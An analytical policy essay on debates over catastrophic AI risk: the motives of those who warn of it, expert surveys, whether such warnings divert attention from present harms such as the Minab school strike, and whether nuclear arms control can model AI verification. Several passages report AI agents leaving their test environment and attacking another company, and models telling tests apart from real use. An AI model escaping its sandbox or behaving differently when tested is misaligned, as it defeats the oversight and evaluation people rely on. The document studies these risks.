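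A company that warns of catastrophe also advertises AI's power, which may attract investors to the company and may make officials want to maintain close ties with it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, attributes both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian promises about AI to the same flawed metaphors.

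Regulation can also favor the companies that ask for it. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits and tests, a company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $20 million would have to close. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Lewis Liu, the founder of the AI company Eigen Technologies, complained that the declaration reflected "an agenda set by those Big Tech companies." He said startups feared that big companies would stifle open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. City A.M.'s *AI* also quotes the British AI minister as saying he would "absolutely hate" to see the big laboratories capture regulation. The size of this danger depends on how lawmakers write the rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk only in models whose training took a very large amount of computation, which spares most startups.

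The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the Bletchley Declaration because it thought talk of extinction would hold AI back. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Castro asked why policymakers would fund a technology that might bring the world closer to catastrophe. He argued that the signatories had legitimized a belief in existential risk that many leading researchers reject as speculation. He attributed the belief's rise partly to donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and accused Britain of using it to raise its international standing. He thought the United States had the most to lose, since most of the signatories had no frontier AI companies for future rules to restrict, and he wanted Washington to promote its own definitions and testing methods instead.

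Castro read more into the Bletchley Declaration than it contains, since the signatories did not mention existential risk. He had better evidence in a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris, who warned of AI threats that could "endanger the very existence of humanity." His fear that such language would turn governments against AI has not come true in the United States, where three years later the president was promising to encourage AI and refusing to restrain it.

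As with Anthropic's call for a slowdown, a motive for making a claim is not evidence against it. It is sensible to look for people who don't share the motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sinha mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Such people may be wrong, but they are not protecting an employer. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the evidence for it does not depend on OpenAI's account.

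The motives behind such warnings can also be hard to read. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so Anthropic may have warned about accelerating progress mainly to protect itself legally. But many investors would hope to hear that progress is accelerating.

Critics of regulation have money at stake too. Liu's company sold AI products, and the Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help fund. After the break-in, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open technology for AI security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort that presents open-source models as safety tools while governments might restrict them. The alliance did have a real grievance, because Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend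 itself. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their frontier models' cybersecurity abilities, so Hugging Face couldn't use those.

### Expert assessments and surveys

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the scientific review that Britain commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, published that February, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report had firmer evidence about misuse than about loss of control. AI systems could already find software flaws and write malicious code, and criminals and state-linked hackers were using them. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

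The experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. They reported that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to find dangerous abilities before release.

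That assessment predates the summer's break-ins. The UN's scientific panel published its account of the Hugging Face case in September, but it is mandated to summarize evidence and leave policy to governments. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, so officials should not treat the two as fully independent. He told the Security Council that month that the dangers were "real and imminent," which went well beyond what the experts had agreed in February.

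For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one of the largest surveys on the subject, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

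The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents got a narrower question, about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number, but it produced the higher one. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such figures. They also note criticism that surveys in this series may be biased by who chooses to reply. The results are now three years old, and they are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

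### What remains in dispute

Few people now dispute what the AI systems did in 2026. Woodward and Bengio disagree about what to call the July break-in, but both accept that an agent left its test environment and attacked another company. They would probably also agree that AI has made software flaws much easier to find. These dangers are hard to dismiss as science fiction because the companies and their victims have documented the incidents.

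The two sides now disagree about what comes next. Bengio sees the escapes as early signs of systems that people may be unable to stop, while someone who shares Narayanan's view can see them as engineering failures of a kind that other industries have learned to prevent. Evidence will come from whether escapes continue after the companies have tightened their tests, and from the effects of automated research. If automated research led to a burst of progress in abilities that are hard to check, that would undermine the comparison with electricity.

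Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof until better evidence is available. Narayanan and Kapoor would place it on governments that want to restrict AI, while Bengio, who wants governments to license frontier systems, would place it on the companies. Some proposals can be justified without resolving this disagreement. Common reporting of AI incidents and outside testing for cyberattack skills would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity as a whole, so they meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for sensible policy. A halt does not meet it, because its drawbacks are justified only if the danger is large.

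## The case that catastrophic risk diverts attention from present harms

Some critics worry less about whether AI could end humanity than about the harm it does to people while governments discuss that possibility. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*, published in Scientific American in 2023. They listed wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also said that AI helps spread hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and that software for managing workers helps employers underpay them. They complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics who depend on industry money.

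The editors of *Nature* made this argument in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes their headline: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." At the Bletchley summit that November, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and other civil society groups urged governments to prioritize well-established harms in people's daily lives over frontier AI. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, told City A.M. that the powerful systems of the previous ten years were "already doing real harms," which journalists and incident databases had documented.

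A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee was concerned about different present dangers, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, and it did not rule out a catastrophe. So people who agree that extinction gets too much attention may disagree about what should get more.

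### The strike on a school in Minab

Critics of military AI make a similar complaint. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that the Pentagon is shortening the time from data to strike, although no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after an attack gravely harms civilians.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It also concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building, not the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed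 experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. The US government rejected the findings. It has not accepted responsibility or published the Pentagon's investigation, and in March Trump said he thought Iran had done it.

AI's role is less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Most of what is known about the school comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes their account. American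 databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old record went into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

The officials alleged that some users relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records. It isn't clear why. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." After the strike, the company added features that check for reasons to reject a target, and they have reportedly caught some errors. The new features suggest that software could have helped, but they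 don't show that Maven malfunctioned in February.

Planners could have made the same mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Minab differed, if the officials are right, because software cut hours of work on target lists to minutes and the pace of the attack left little time for further checks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error," he said. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia.

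Minab is a good reason to pay attention to AI-assisted targeting, but it is weak evidence that warnings about catastrophic risk divert attention from present harms. The Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. But the administration that fought the war dismisses warnings about extinction, so those warnings probably did not distract it from protecting civilians.

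### Four claims about diversion

"Diversion" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Where attention may shift | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms | Experiments in which warnings of catastrophe lower that worry |
| Official agendas | Governments discuss catastrophe in time they would have given to present harms | Counts of meetings and agenda items over several years |
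| Money and staff | Frontier AI programs grow at the expense of work on present harms | Budgets and staff lists that show a transfer |
| Legal scope | Rules aimed at catastrophe leave out systems that do harm now | Successive drafts in which a present harm disappears as catastrophe comes in |

A critic has to show both that work on present harms has suffered and that talk of catastrophe is the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, applies this test to the complaint that warnings of extinction feed hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people afraid. Even if the warnings did attract investment, that alone would not show that anyone neglected present harms.

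### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that catastrophic risk diverts public concern from present harms in three online experiments. They preregistered their hypotheses so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

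Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

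In the main questions, participants made three kinds of judgment. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance they gave an outcome of happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it did. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

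| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
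| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people slightly more worried about existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of its range. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first experiment that worry rose too. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

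One result does suggest diversion. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. The paper's title flatly denies diversion, which goes a little beyond these mixed results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

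The experiments provide little evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, because worrying about one doesn't require worrying less about the other. A foreign ministry with four people working on AI has to divide them between meetings held at the same time. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than hearing three years of speeches by company heads and the UN secretary-general.

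In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

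Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These scores are relative, so a respondent who found all four messages convincing still had to call one the least compelling. The survey measured which messages people found persuasive, not whether they later signed anything or called anyone, or whether hearing about extinction made them care less about jobs.

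Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign groups and want governments to reduce catastrophic risk. They advise winning public support by talking about jobs and children. This would reverse what the critics fear, because campaigners would use concern about present harms to get action on catastrophe.

They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Extinction has evidently not taken up much public attention. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public ranks low. Warnings about extinction may therefore still take up a good deal of ministers' time.

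### Agendas, budgets and the scope of rules

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effect of a focus on catastrophic risk on official agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A fair test would need records from before and after 2023, when talk of extinction reached governments. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review that sorted 200 sets of AI guidelines by whether they were mainly about current problems, hypothetical future ones or both, offers a possible method. Sorting more recent official texts the same way would show whether the balance has changed, but not why.

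The Bletchley agenda gives the critics some support. The British government scheduled four roundtables on risk for the first day. Misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities and loss of control each had their own roundtable, while election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality shared the fourth. But Britain called the summit because of frontier AI, and it probably would not otherwise have invited the same governments to a two-day summit on discrimination.

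The UN Security Council is a better test of whether catastrophic risk diverts attention, because its members can choose from many other subjects. Two months after France's September 2026 meeting on loss of control, the Council debated technology and conflict, and O'Connor reports that Iran's ambassador condemned the use of AI in the war. In December the Council passed its resolution on protecting hospitals. A few meetings are weak evidence, but the Council's only binding step that autumn concerned harm in present wars.

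Arvind Narayanan once found the diversion argument convincing but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He also saw no sign of such diversion among groups that lobby governments. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, people working on catastrophic risk and people working on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, despite their reluctance to cooperate. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests and told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms. Trump revoked the entire order on his first day back in office, which was a setback for both groups.

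The best evidence of a shift in money and staff comes from Britain. In 2023 Rishi Sunak promised that the AI Safety Institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, City A.M. reported. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. That looks like what the critics predicted, but the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The announcement came days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, so ministers may have been adjusting to Washington.

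Britain gave the institute's predecessor, a task force on frontier AI, an initial £100 million, but that figure alone doesn't show diversion. A critic would need to find that the regulators who handle discrimination, privacy or working conditions lost money or experts to the task force. They may have lost neither if the money was new.

The legal omission that matters most for a case like Minab is the exemption for armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Maven without complying with it. The Council of Europe's convention also leaves out national defense. Talk of extinction did not create the EU exemption. The European Commission's first draft left out military systems in April 2021, and by December 2022, five months before the extinction statement, the member states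 had agreed to leave out national security as well. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, which is enough to explain the exemption.

Legislators added the AI Act's duties on "systemic risk" late in the drafting, to existing rules on hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of those older rules because it was worried about costs to business and about technical standards that were not ready. In this case the push to delay rules on present harms came from concern about economic competitiveness rather than fear of catastrophe.

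### Whether both dangers need the same measures

People who reject the diversion argument often reply that the same measures would help with both kinds of danger. After Minab, Larry Lewis said the biggest risk was not whether a human or a machine makes a decision but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." An AI company investigating an agent that has left its test environment needs the same habit of checking. Whistleblower protection, records of what a system did, incident reports, outside testing, and clear rules about who has the authority to stop a system would be useful in both cases.

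Another reply is that present harms may themselves add up to a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligent system or some other sudden event overwhelms humanity. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. Disinformation weakens trust in elections, surveillance weakens opposition, automation unsettles the economy, and cyberattacks wear down essential services. Each problem may look manageable alone, but together they leave a society less able to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

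*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that AI well short of human level can worsen existing dangers. Torpey describes a possible example. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that produced a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Chatbot errors are common and usually cause no more than embarrassment, but this one could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

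If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that neglects present harms also neglects one route to catastrophe. But almost any harm might contribute to a collapse, and nobody knows how much strain a society can take, so a negotiator could not easily write a limit on "accumulated" harm or check whether another state was respecting it. The argument is more useful to governments deciding what to monitor at home than to diplomats drafting a treaty.

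### Where the two concerns compete

Some measures force a choice between addressing catastrophic risk and addressing present harms. A testing institute with ten biologists and no employment lawyers will learn more about whether a model can help design a virus than about whether it rejects older job applicants. Rules that apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computation do not cover a simple program that denies people welfare payments. The halt to frontier training that Barnett and Scher propose would leave in place the systems already used in policing and war.

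Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer can't take it back from a terrorist. But outside researchers need access to look for bias, and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect may want to adapt the model themselves. Restricting open models to prevent a biological attack would make both more difficult.

Checks on customers may help an AI company notice someone who is trying to build a weapon, but they can also reduce privacy, because the company has to collect information about everyone else. Companies and armies have good reasons to hide the details of dangerous models, but this secrecy makes it harder for the families in Minab to find out why missiles hit the school.

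In diplomacy, the choice between addressing catastrophic risk and present harms may depend on which governments are negotiating. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens might sign a ban on AI-designed biological weapons but refuse any text that condemns surveillance. Negotiators who wanted its signature would then have to decide whether to leave surveillance out.

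## Whether nuclear arms control is a sound model for AI

Many people who want governments to agree on limits for AI cite nuclear arms control as proof that bitter rivals can reach such agreements. They began making the comparison within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Elon Musk said AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Guterres proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and Altman suggested a regulator like the US commission that licenses nuclear plants.

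People usually compare AI to nuclear weapons because of the size of the danger, but the size of a danger does not determine whether states can control it. Nuclear arms control worked, as far as it did, for practical reasons, such as how hard plutonium is to make and how easily satellites can photograph missile silos. Someone could therefore believe that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and still doubt that inspectors could find it.

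### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Limited, since nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy | Large, in almost every industry |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, though data and methods matter too |
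| Visibility | Large plants and test explosions | Large data centers, whose purpose is hard to tell from outside |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months |
| Where the danger lies | Mostly in use | In use and, if loss of control is possible, in development |

Private ownership of AI need not prevent arms control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to make its companies comply, as governments have done under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty took effect in 1997, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under it. It would be harder to get a government to restrain companies it relies on for economic growth and military power.

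AI's civilian value is a more serious problem for the nuclear model. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept IAEA inspections because nuclear energy was a small, separate industry, so an inspector at a power plant learned almost nothing about the country's tanks and aircraft. AI inspections would expose much more, which is why they consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Their objection is strong against inspecting models but weaker against counting chips, which reveals much less.

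Nuclear inspectors also know what to count, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only two isotopes are suitable for a bomb, and one of them does not occur naturally. The IAEA can therefore define a "significant quantity," roughly the amount needed for a first weapon, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Nobody can set such a figure for chips, because a better method can produce a more dangerous model on the same hardware.

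Advanced chips have a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that smugglers have already moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. They add that even one old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. AI negotiators would therefore have to choose a numerical threshold, whereas the nuclear treaties could use the line between having a bomb and not having one.

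It was sometimes hard to tell even whether a country had a nuclear bomb. American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in August 1949, but analysts still argued about whether a weapon had produced them, and Panda writes that Truman apparently kept his doubts well beyond that year. A laboratory that trained a far more capable AI model would produce no fallout for other countries to collect.

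AI also changes faster than states negotiate arms-control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on the START treaty in 1982 and signed it in 1991. A negotiation of the same length that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2017, the year researchers published the basic design of today's language models.

A warhead in storage is harmless unless someone uses it or has an accident with it, so a treaty can let states keep some. That reasoning applies to misuse of AI but not to loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them, and a ban on certain uses would not have stopped them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that proposals to govern computing power assume that AI may become an autonomous power. People who expect AI to be a normal technology care more about how institutions adopt it, and would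 see little reason to inspect a training run.

### What the nuclear agreements achieved

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, went further than any arms control treaty since. It built on a report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who wanted an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. This would have made inspection easy, because anyone else running an enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

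*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that scholars blame the Baruch Plan's failure on secrecy, fears for national sovereignty and domestic politics, as well as Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Some have proposed a similar international monopoly on frontier AI models. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a private data center was doing, but the United States and China would have to hand over an industry that both are counting on for their future.

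The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 placed fewer limits on countries with nuclear weapons than on those without them. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work toward disarmament. The treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. In 2026, nine do. American alliances also helped limit the spread, since countries under American protection had less need for a bomb of their own.

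The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an unequal bargain, and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes have not disarmed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) report in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the 2026 conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed document, and that negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft.

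A similar bargain for AI would have to offer something to countries without frontier models. "Chips for Peace" proposes sharing the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it and keeping chips from those that stay out. Sharing AI would be easier in one respect than sharing nuclear technology, because a company can let a hospital abroad use a model over the internet without handing it over, whereas a supplier can't easily take back a reactor. But because the company can also cut the hospital off, governments that resent the NPT may not want to depend on Washington or Beijing for access.

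The IAEA checks that a country's nuclear material is where the country says it is. For years its inspectors looked mainly at declared sites, and Iraq hid a weapons program from them until the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it. Governments then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors did catch a discrepancy in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. But the IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

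The first US-Soviet treaties relied on what each side could see for itself. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. If negotiators cap computing power because it is the visible input to AI, they should expect developers to work harder on inputs that are not visible.

In 1987 the two countries went further, agreeing to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. One banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked just like a permitted one, the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how experts distinguished the two by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors didn't have to take a warhead apart. Such treaties helped reduce the world's nuclear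 stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though the end of the Cold War also contributed a lot.

Most of these treaties are now gone. McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that people began to borrow from nuclear arms control for AI after several nuclear agreements had collapsed. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

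The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI treaty without verification. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the convention gave it no right to inspect the site, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said that inspections would miss violations and expose biotechnology companies' secrets. Skeptics now make very similar arguments about AI. The convention did help make biological weapons disreputable, and no government openly claims a right to them. A similar stigma would have some value for AI, but it would not reassure a government that feared losing a race to a rival that cheated.

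### What an inspector could detect

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips perform each second. In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report any run of more than 10^26 operations. A leading chip of that time performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 and would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The last column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

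| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

A government that wants to train an AI model quickly needs a site that uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Such a site is hard to hide because satellites can see the building and its cooling equipment, and somebody has to supply the chips and the power. A government could hide 1,000 chips in an ordinary office building, but training the model would then take eight years, and it would be long out of date by the time it was finished.

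Better algorithms weaken this limit. If researchers halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer needs an eighth as much, and 1,000 chips can do the work in about a year. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would have to visit a growing number of ordinary data centers.

A developer can also spread a training run across many sites. Twenty buildings with 5,000 chips each can match one with 100,000 if they work together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheaters to try this, so they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

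Trained models can be copied, which weakens a limit on training in a way that has no nuclear parallel. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium gives a thief enough for about one bomb and leaves the owner with 8 kilograms less. Someone who steals a copy of a trained model skips the 29-day training run and can make as many further copies as there are chips to run them. Developers may also publish the model themselves. An inspector who watched the original training run would not see later theft or publication, so a limit on training also needs strong security for the finished models.

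### Proposals for verification

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They divide the job in two. Inspectors must check that a country's declared AI work is what it says it is, and that it has no undeclared work on a similar scale. They propose six methods, which overlap so that one can catch what another misses:

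- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signs of activity
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

The third method works like an audit. A company declares what its chips did last month. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of that work on a separate computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then compare the total declared work with an estimate based on power meter readings. Any unexplained chip time could have gone into a secret project.

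Small errors in an audit could hide an entire training run. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million. If the audit is accurate only to within 5 percent, the owner could in principle divert 3.6 million chip-hours a month undetected, enough for a full secret run in about 19 months. Inspectors would need better meters or a second source of evidence, such as whistleblowers.

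Scher and Thiergart favor a cruder approach that needs less trust. Chips that train a model together must exchange a great deal of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between them. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not need to see the company's code.

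Much of this technology does not exist yet. Nobody has built a computer center that both the American and Chinese governments would trust to rerun secret work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. A government might also doubt that a rival's chips record their activity accurately, especially if the rival made them. The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but they depend on staff daring to report their own government. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, because inspectors could already count chips and install cameras.

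*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development. Inspectors would stay at declared sites and measure power, heat and network traffic. If they could not tell whether chips were being used for something forbidden, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This might work with today's tools, but governments would have to let very expensive equipment stand idle because an inspector was unsure.

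Even perfect inspection would show only that a country had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues concede that someone must still show that the rule makes people safer, which a cap on operations may not do. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the neutron test gave a physical measurement that experts on both sides accepted, while no comparable measurement shows that an AI system is harmless. Software inside military systems is even harder to check. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, doubts that states could verify limits on AI in nuclear forces even with very intrusive inspections.

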